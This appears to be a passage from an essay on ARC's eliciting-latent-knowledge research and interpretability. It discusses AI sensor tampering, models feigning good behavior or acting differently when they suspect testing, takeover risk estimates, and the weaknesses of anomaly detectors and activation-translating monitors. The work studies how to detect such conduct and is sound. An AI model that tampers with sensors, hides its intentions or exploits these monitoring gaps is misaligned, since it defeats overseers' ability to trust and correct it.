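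Xu hopes that an AI that uses the same algorithm to add larger numbers than before will count as doing the same thing. Filan objects that, described generally enough, the murderous AI also does the same thing every day, since it is always waiting until it can take over. Xu calls this objection extremely valid. Surprise accounting might help a little, since a thousand separate kinds of defense should take more bits to describe than one kind with a few adjustable details. But a grouping that saves bits may not separate the behavior the owner wants from the kind they fear.

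The explanation also has to be specific enough to separate the mechanisms. ARC hoped that an efficient search could always find such an explanation, but had neither a strong argument for this nor a clear counterexample in the worst case. If no efficient method could separate tampering from good actions, even with perfect labels to learn from, then according to ARC the model in a deep sense wouldn't "know" that it was tampering. This offers an answer to how much work a reporter may do before it is finding the answer for itself. On this view, a predictor knows something only if some feasible training could get a reporter to extract it, so what the predictor knows depends partly on how well people can search.

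### Where the two histories meet

If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a clever defense against theft is as new as tampering with the camera. Christiano admits that his method may then flag both, and he sees no remedy when there is only one sensor. He writes that defining "the diamond is safe" as the normal reason for the camera to show a diamond "fundamentally can't distinguish between different parts of the causal path."

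Normally, nobody steals the diamond, so it stays on its pedestal, light from it reaches the lens, and the camera produces a picture. With a clever defense, the diamond stays for a different reason, but the later steps are the same. With a picture held over the lens, only the steps from the light onward are the same. Nothing about how the camera works is a reason to accept one of these cases and reject the other. The same choice between a near and a far cause arose for the frog.

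Christiano's remedy is to add a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera responds to light from the diamond and the plate responds to its weight, so the diamond is the last common cause of their readings. A successful defense affects both sensors by keeping the diamond in place. A robber who covers the lens and puts a weight on the plate affects each sensor separately, without acting through the diamond.

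To turn this into a test, Christiano asks for an explanation of why the two sensors show the diamond as safe *together*. Suppose the diamond is safe in half the training runs and both sensors always report its state correctly. If the sensors were unrelated, both would show it as safe in only a quarter of the runs (½ × ½ = ¼), but they do so in half. The difference of ¼ is their covariance, and the diamond's actual state explains it. The training runs must include some thefts that the sensors detect, because two readings that never change have no covariance.

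For a new plan, the method considers explanations that account for both nearly all of this agreement in training and each sensor's reading on the new plan. It picks the one that explains the least of the agreement on the new plan.

If the new plan is a clever defense, the explanation can't account for either sensor's reading without the fact that the defense keeps the diamond safe, or for the training runs without the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree. These two facts also explain why the sensors agree now, so the method raises no alarm. If the new plan is tampering, an explanation can include the robber's effects on the camera and on the plate but leave out the fact that one decision by the robber caused both. That fact explained almost nothing in training, so the explanation still qualifies without it. Under this explanation, the agreement on the new plan is a coincidence,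 so the method raises an alarm.

Christiano thought this could work for simple explanations but mostly set it aside until ARC knew more about what its explanations would look like. He also proposed a toy version in which a robot and a robber push rocks and a diamond around a grid with two cameras and a pressure plate. In his example of tampering, diamond-colored objects end up in front of the cameras, and an object that weighs the same as the diamond ends up on the plate.

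Suppose instead that one rock has both the right color and the right weight. Both sensors' readings then trace back to the rock, just as they normally trace back to the diamond. Two sensors can direct us to an object rather than the light it reflects, but they don't determine what kind of object it must be. A third sensor that measured hardness would rule out some of the fakes.

Christiano also excludes the rock another way, by seeking to explain why the object looks the same over time. Normally it does because small disturbances don't rearrange a diamond's atoms. This explanation would fail if a robber swapped the diamond for a perfect copy, because the swap is an enormous disturbance that happens to leave everything looking the same. But this only helps if researchers require an explanation of the object's history as well as its present effects on the sensors.

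Dretske used several causal routes for a similar purpose in his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation." He imagined an animal that can detect a harmful substance by two cues, say a smell and a certain look, each of which puts it in the same inner state. Either cue can produce the state without the other, so the state seems to represent the substance behind both rather than either cue. Dretske then considered the objection that the state might represent "this smell or this look." He replied that an animal capable of learning can always acquire new cues, so there is no fixed list of cues for the state to represent, while the substance stays the same.

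ARC can't easily use this reply, because the vault has a fixed set of sensors and the predictor only has to forecast what they will show. But ARC also needs less than Dretske did. He wanted something about the animal to determine what its state represents, whereas ARC lets the owner choose the sensors and asks only why the predictor expects them to agree. An owner who installs a camera and a pressure plate picks out an object on a pedestal. If the owner put two cameras behind a single lens, their causal histories would meet at the light in the lens, and a picture held in front of it would pass. The remedy lets the owner specify a distant cause, but it doesn't show that the predictor's states are about that cause regardless of what anyone wants.

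ARC's researchers have also considered testing what happens when the system carries out only part of a plan. Half of an honest defense may let the thief take the diamond, but then both sensors will show that it is gone. Half of a plan to tamper may leave the camera showing a diamond and the plate showing nothing. This is a clever way to expose tampering, but it fails when the thief is the one who tampers. If the AI plans to guard both sensors against the thief, half of its plan leaves one unguarded, so the sensors may disagree, which makes the honest plan look like tampering.

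### Trusting "safe" only when every gloss agrees

We could treat glosses with the same caution. Let S be a set of glosses that people accept in advance, and let V(x; g) be 1 if the predictor's states mean, under gloss g, that the diamond is safe on run x, and 0 otherwise. The owner trusts "safe" only if

the smallest value of V(x; g), over every g in S, is 1.

The restricted requirement for clear cases allowed a reporter to answer wrongly when the glosses disagreed. Under this rule, disagreement is a reason for the owner not to act. For the predictor with four stored types of plan, one gloss counts A and C as "safe" and B and D as "gone," while another counts A, C and D as "safe." Both fit all the training runs. Because they disagree about D, the hidden theft, the owner doesn't trust a plan of that type. Both count C, where there is a picture but no theft, as "safe," so the owner accepts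 a plan that the anomaly detector would have flagged.

However, the result depends on which glosses are in S. If S contains only the second one, the hidden theft passes. If S contains every gloss that fits the training runs, then for any new kind of plan, the predictor's state will mean "gone" under some gloss, and the owner can never trust such a plan. Christiano's method has the same difficulty if researchers can accept or reject individual cases, but he can exclude a set of reasons that explains too little of the training behavior. Both of our glosses fit the training runs perfectly, so a similar test couldn't exclude either one.

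The rule suits an owner who loses little by rejecting a good plan. But if nearly every plan is new in some way, and rejecting them all would mean losing the diamond, the owner will have to trust some glosses more than others.

### Detectors on quirky language models

Nobody can yet test ARC's full method, because nobody can find the explanations it needs. But researchers have tested simpler detectors, which learn what a model's internal activity normally looks like and flag activity that differs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions in two ways. The models were supposed to answer correctly if a name like "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if a name like "Bob" appeared.

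They then trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with both kinds of name. They used 16 names of each kind and kept the test names out of the detectors' training, because if Alice were the only name of its kind, a detector could succeed just by detecting its absence.

They scored the detectors by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are averages over the detectors for some of the tasks:

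| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama's score for hemispheres means little, because it never properly learned to answer differently for Bob. The population questions are also a poor test, since the balance of true and false answers changed drastically between the easy and hard questions. But Llama did learn the two ways of judging sentiment, and the detectors still did hardly better than chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

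Their result most relevant to the vault concerns questions where Alice and Bob give the *same* answer, much as an honest defense and tampering both produce a picture of a diamond. One of the better Mistral detectors scored 0.841 on these questions and 0.807 on questions where their answers differed. So the detectors were detecting something about how the model reached its answer, not just the answer itself.

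It is less clear that the detectors were picking up reasons. Most of them measured how far the model's activity was from normal, and these tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Others estimated how much parts of the network affected the choice between "yes" and "no," which is closer to what ARC means by a mechanism. These were no better overall, though they did modestly better than chance in some cases where the distance measures failed completely. The experiment is good evidence that unusual processing can be detected, but it is a weak test of whether an explanation can separate good reasons from bad ones.

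### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's plans in 2026

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of its agenda. ARC recommends his posts to its readers. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) argues that an explanation can't explain everything. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two appeared together in its training text, and there is little more to explain. But if we may treat this as a brute fact, we might also treat "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as one. A model that was only pretending to behave well would then pass as normal. ARC would have to distinguish these cases, and Matolcsi didn't see how it could.

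In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything a model computes and to accept brute facts only about the data the model receives, preferring simple ones. The fact that "Barack" comes before "Obama" is simple to state, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC wouldn't accept it as a starting point. The researcher added that the concern had looked worse when ARC thought of explanations as "determined by our preferences and capacity allocation."

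This is a good answer to Matolcsi's question about where explanation should stop, if ARC can carry it out. It removes one way for people's purposes to influence the explanation, but people still have to choose the clean runs, the tolerance and the sensors. Another ARC researcher, replying to Matolcsi, counts false alarms among the objections that worry him most. Suppose a thief attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI defends the diamond with its own swarm. The diamond stays where it was, but it is hard to believe any detector would treat this defense as the usual reason and still flag tampering.

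ARC has since shifted toward a more limited goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as estimating a network's behavior more accurately than one could by running it on random inputs. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC explains how this could make AI safer. ARC would record the structure that a model acquires during training, use it to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is very small. The researcher lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and mostly deprioritized, and writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

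In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announces that he is ARC's executive director again and gives it about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He still believes explanations will help define training goals in terms of the causes of what we observe, but says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably harder. In the discussion below the post, someone replying on ARC's behalf calls the current ideas about identifying a diamond as the cause of what the sensors show "far from a complete story."

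Another reader there objects that even a complete account of a model's computation wouldn't determine which distinctions matter to people. ARC's current approach leaves that choice to whoever asks the question. Its estimator would never output that a model is "trying" to take over, but someone could ask it how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. That estimate should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take over. But it would stay low if no investigation could detect the takeover, and ARC accepts in its reply that such cases will require it to return to the philosophical problem of referring to the causes of what people observe.

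## Trained networks that admit several readings

The vault predictors were imaginary, and each had only a few states, chosen to show how several interpretations could fit. A real trained network might admit fewer interpretations. Researchers have studied this in language models and in networks small enough to search completely, and there is also a logical argument that applies to any network.

### A dictionary that makes the teacher right

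A reporter could answer questions without simulating anyone. It could use a dictionary that links each word in a question to something inside the predictor, then look up the value of that thing. Training would still have to select the dictionary. The only feedback comes from the teacher, who labels the answers, so training would favor whichever dictionary makes the teacher's answers come out true.

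Suppose a predictor records the locations of two stones. Record 1 follows the diamond, and record 2 follows a glass copy that the owner keeps in a drawer. In a hidden swap, a thief takes the diamond and leaves the copy on the pedestal, which fools the teacher. The question is always "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

| | Ordinary run | Open theft | Hidden swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | pedestal | thief's bag | thief's bag |
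| Record 2 | drawer | drawer | pedestal |
| Answer if "the diamond" means record 1 | yes | no | no |
| Answer if "the diamond" means record 2 | no | no | yes |
| Answer if "the diamond" means any stone on the pedestal | yes | no | yes |
| Teacher's label | yes | no | yes |

Only the dictionary that defines "the diamond" as any stone on the pedestal matches every label. A reporter that uses it gets all its answers from the predictor and still repeats the teacher's mistake. If the training runs include no hidden swaps, the labels fit this dictionary and the one that uses record 1 equally well.

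Logicians call such a dictionary an *interpretation*, and truth under some interpretation or other is cheap. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under at least one. The objects in the interpretation can be anything, provided that there are enough of them, so neurons would do. We can also scramble an interpretation, by exchanging the objects and changing what the words apply to in the same way, and all the same sentences will still be true. Worries of this kind go back at least to Newman in 1928, as Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

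But someone who examined the predictor would see that record 1 follows a single stone through the swap, which is a good reason to use it for a question about that stone. So labels and logic don't settle the interpretation, but the predictor's workings might. One proposed remedy is to train the reporter on answers from people who have studied the mechanism, and to trace each inner state from its first appearance in training. This will help only if the people who study a mechanism can agree on what it is.

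### How many ways to compute XOR?

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms people can understand. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's standards pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With so few neurons, they could list every candidate explanation.

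They first looked for *circuits*, subsets of the neurons and connections that still give the right outputs with everything else removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Each circuit allowed 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

One neuron can be read as two different gates for the same reason that the three-range circuit could. If a neuron adds two binary inputs, its activation can be 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we group 1 with 2, and an AND gate if we group 1 with 0. Either grouping limits how we can interpret later neurons. Méloux and colleagues didn't count readings that only swap 0 and 1, so their total excludes the harmless relabeling of AND and OR gates.

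Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Several combinations of simpler gates compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A." They listed 56 formulas and tested two algorithms by hand. To test a match, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that match the prediction is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Both algorithms scored 100 percent, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

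Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one such fit, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, though not significantly beyond four gates. This offers some hope that networks trained on many tasks allow fewer explanations. But in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

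I don't think the 85 circuits are rival accounts of what the network does. A circuit passes the test if it can do the job with the rest of the network removed. If a plane can fly on either engine, each engine would pass the same test, even though both are running. The test is too weak to identify the mechanism of the intact network, even though the researchers know its weights and activations exactly. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation would have to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any out.

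The gate interpretations are a better case of an indeterminate mechanism. Even when we know everything about one circuit, its activations allow more than one account of the steps it goes through. This indeterminacy doesn't involve content about the world, because nobody has said what the inputs stand for. The result is awkward for Egan, who includes both the function computed and the algorithm in the theory proper. The function is XOR on all 45,543 readings, but the algorithm seems to depend on how we group the activations. She could say that the weights and activations explain the behavior and the gates only summarize them, but this would make the theory proper less like the explanations cognitive scientists give.

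Philosophers of science often welcome several explanations of the same thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and the level that matters most depends largely on their goal. This is right about levels, but Méloux and colleagues kept the goal and the kind of explanation fixed and still found accounts that contradict each other.

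The paper also discusses a more practical reply, which is that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Several competing explanations could then be equally good. That would satisfy an engineer who wants to change the output, but not the vault's owner if one explanation of the predictor included a step for "the theft succeeds" and another didn't, because the choice between them could decide whether the predictor knows about the theft.

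### Finding an algorithm in an untrained network

In a large network, a step of an algorithm may correspond to a pattern across many neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of those coordinates to each step. They swap them between two runs, convert the result back to activations and see what the network does. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the space of activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if the map could be any reversible function.

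They proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. The map can then, in effect, carry out the algorithm itself. Roughly, it can identify each input from its activations and compute what the algorithm would do with it. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires.

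Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name the recipient, Juana. The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The researchers looked for this algorithm in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

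Only the two larger models had learned the task. Yet a sufficiently complex map reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained models of every size, which still had random weights. In the largest model, a complex map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly with the model's performance.

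I think this shows that the method is weak, because a perfect score means very little when the map is complex. A network with random weights can't do the task, so it would be odd to conclude that it uses the algorithm, or that its states are ambiguous between this algorithm and others. Another test by Sutter and colleagues supports this reading. A map trained on some people's names had low accuracy on others, as one would expect if it had learned facts about particular names.

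The theorem also guarantees more than anyone can achieve in practice. In a second task, a small network received two pairs of inputs and had to detect when both pairs matched or both differed. For an algorithm that checks each pair separately, complex maps scored over 80 percent even on untrained networks. But for an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, all the maps stayed near 50 percent, probably because even the complex map was too small.

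One remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues are drawn to it because linear maps follow the model's performance so closely, but they say they can't justify the preference formally. There is also good evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. Anyone who limits the map's complexity is deciding how much of the computation it may do, and the same decision came up when we asked how much a reporter may compute before it is finding the answer for itself.

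### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

An earlier series of experiments tried to find a model's knowledge without labels, so that the teacher's mistakes couldn't affect the result. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search*. A researcher gives a language model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No," and records its activations. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations, then learns to turn these into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. The training minimizes

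[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes answers near fifty-fifty. Burns and colleagues hoped that few things inside a model besides its knowledge would be consistent this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions is as consistent as truth. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for all others. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the total loss is zero, and a probe that finds the truth can't do better.

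The researchers then tested what such probes learn in practice, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They gave the model movie reviews, and the probes were meant to detect whether each review was positive. When the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

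This result, too, reflects a weak method and is not evidence of indeterminate content. The activations contained information about both the review and the added word, and probes trained on correct labels still worked well. Without labels, a probe learns whatever is most prominent. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the original method removes the most prominent difference, which is between the "Yes" and "No" versions, and implicitly assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. Researchers can improve the probes by removing more distracting features, as long as they can tell which ones those are.

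This is harder when the distraction is somebody's opinion. In another experiment, the prompt included a statement that Alice, an expert, thought the review was positive or negative. The researchers chose her opinion at random, and the probes learned to predict it instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and her view of a new example had to be inferred. Nearly half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search predicted her answer, though other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct one.

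Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble. A model that predicts internet text needs to track what many people believe, and each person's beliefs are roughly consistent, so a search for consistent states could find any one person's beliefs. They add that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labeling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

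In a footnote, they admit that they can't say exactly what their probes found. The feature might track Alice's opinion, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her sentence matches the one at the end of the prompt. Both descriptions fit all the data from that experiment. This is closer to indeterminate content, but an experimenter could test the two descriptions by expressing Alice's opinion without either word.

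### Requiring the network to use the information

Realists about content can reply that all of these examples leave out something important. An interpretation should count only if the network uses the information in question. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions and describes an earlier proposal by Harding as similar. An inner state R of a system represents a feature z if:

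- R carries information about z;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to z;
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior.

Yetman uses the example of a map of Toronto. Besides information about the streets, the map carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but nobody uses that to find their way. If you could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, you wouldn't be exploiting its information about the streets. Someone who always holds the map upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Yetman therefore rejects Shea's requirement that representations explain success, and requires only robust behavior.

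These conditions exclude many states. The untrained Pythia models don't reliably name the right person, so none of their states enables them to. Detecting "Banana" with a probe doesn't show that the model uses the word. To test whether a model exploits a state, researchers can change the state and check whether the behavior changes in a way that fits the state's supposed content. Researchers did something similar when they cut a rat's fornix, but they can intervene far more precisely in a network.

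The conditions are less help in choosing between two things that go together. Yetman measures information by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R).

H(z) is the average surprise of learning z, and H(z | R) is the average surprise that remains once we know R. In the 1,000 ordinary runs of the vault, the diamond was there 900 times, so H(z) is about 0.47 bits. The state s1 removes all of that uncertainty, so it carries 0.47 bits about the diamond, and it carries the same amount about the image on camera. It also has a causal role in forecasting the video, but someone still has to decide whether this behavior is related to diamonds or to images. Yetman offers a way to test a proposed z but no rule for proposing one, and stays neutral on whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text.

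Williams examines that last question through similarities of structure. When a language model processes color words, for example, the similarities among its activations modestly match the similarities among the colors themselves. But such matches are easy to find, and this one might exist only because people use words for similar colors in similar ways. Williams argues that a match helps determine content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task. For a model that handles only text, the pattern of word use may explain that success more directly than the colors do. Williams still thinks such models might represent the world, depending on the results of future experiments.

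If researchers restrict the maps and test for use, they deal with the scrambled dictionaries, the untrained networks and the bananas. They still have to choose between far and near causes, such as the diamond and its image, and between groupings that the network's workings support equally well.

### A log of an AI system's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal. He wants researchers to read *propositional attitudes* from AI systems, such as believing or desiring that it is hot outside. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough for this. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans," and either could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. The long-term aim, which Chalmers calls *thought logging*, is to record all of a system's most relevant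 attitudes over time.

Chalmers builds on the program of radical interpretation, from which ELK researchers borrowed their imaginary interpreter. In David Lewis's version, the interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a person and works out the person's beliefs, desires and meanings. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behavior. The vault predictor with a separate state for theft and the one with four stored types of plan make the same forecasts, so Davidson's interpreter would have to treat them alike, while Lewis's could take their workings into account.

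Lewis's problem might still have a single solution even though the physical facts didn't settle which gates the XOR network contains. Chalmers could argue that beliefs don't depend on such details. All the readings of that network agree on its output, and the readings of a larger network might agree on what it believes. Researchers could check this by generating many readings of one network and keeping only the attitudes that appear in all of them, though nobody seems to have tried. The predictor with four stored types of plan suggests that some of the attitudes people care about wouldn't appear in every reading.

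Chalmers also expects that researchers will have to design new categories of attitude, because "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI. He counts even a thermostat as having something like attitudes, since it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. Egan would point out that the 60-degree reading could equally be about the room or the metal strip inside the thermostat, and that people interpret it as being about the room because they want to be warm.

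### Putting activations into words

Some AI companies have moved away from complete explanations toward tools they can use soon. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). At Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift toward research that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who monitor only its written reasoning could miss more. Lindsey also says that investigations of bad behavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

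The most direct way to find out would be to translate the activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to do this. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error,

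‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. To get a score, one divides the error by how widely the activations vary around their average and subtracts the result from 1. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the error is three-tenths of the variation, the score is 0.7, which is typical of the finished systems.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains that nobody can check a description directly against what an activation encodes, so the researchers count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of that activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the English text as taking the place of an ordinary autoencoder's code.

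A code can work perfectly without meaning what it seems to mean. Suppose that, as in the scrambled dictionary, the verbalizer swapped the words "glass" and "diamond" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor learned the same swap. Every reconstruction would be just as accurate, and the scores would be the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

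The descriptions stay readable mainly because of how training begins. Both copies have already been trained on English text. Before the main training, the researchers train the verbalizer to reproduce summaries, written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. This step alone yields a score of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty during later training also helps keep the English intelligible. The system therefore starts with a description of roughly what the passage is about, then adjusts it to preserve as much of the activation as possible.

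An auditor's purpose differs from both of these. If a diamond's absence accounts for only 1 percent of the variation in the activations, a description that omits it can still score 0.99. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies a related gap. The score compares a reconstruction with one activation, not with a set of candidates, so training does not require a description to rule out other accounts. The description "A bright stone is on the pedestal" could help reconstruct the activation without telling the owner whether it is the right stone.

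The scoring may also help explain why the descriptions contain false details. When a text mentions a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king from that dynasty whom the text doesn't mention. This detail could still help the reconstructor get close to the right numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighboring words.

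The researchers have better evidence than the score that the descriptions can be useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with replies still in the original language. In another test, the model was about to complete a couplet with the word "rabbit." The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. Yetman's conditions call for this kind of causal test, and the result is good evidence that the model was using the state to plan its rhyme.

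Descriptions of what a model believes are much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the method to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They can't observe the model's beliefs directly to confirm the result. Instead they show that descriptions of this suspicion appear more often in test transcripts than in real conversations, and less often when they rewrite a test to be more realistic. These checks are sensible, but a state that meant only "this text looks artificial" would also pass them. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. To distinguish suspicion of a test from recognition of artificial text, researchers could try obviously artificial texts that plainly aren't tests, or realistic ones that the model has some other reason to suspect.

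Another kind of translator lets its user choose the topic. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a system that, like ARC's reporter, takes activations and a question in plain English and returns an answer. Its developers test it on information that isn't in the text the model read, such as facts the model learned in training. The question builds in the user's purpose from the start, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that researchers can train such systems only where they already know what the activations contain. In other cases, users have to hope that the training carries over, as ARC did in its first plan, which trained the reporter on answers about simple vaults.

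Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, test whether the verbalizers' descriptions would help an auditor by revealing knowledge that a model hasn't stated, showing that a hint misled it, or exposing something it made up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but on some it could get worse with longer training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the reconstruction score keeps rising slowly with more training. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations on its models, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Developers of such monitors may do better to stop training before the reconstruction score levels off, with the best stopping point depending on what they most want to catch.
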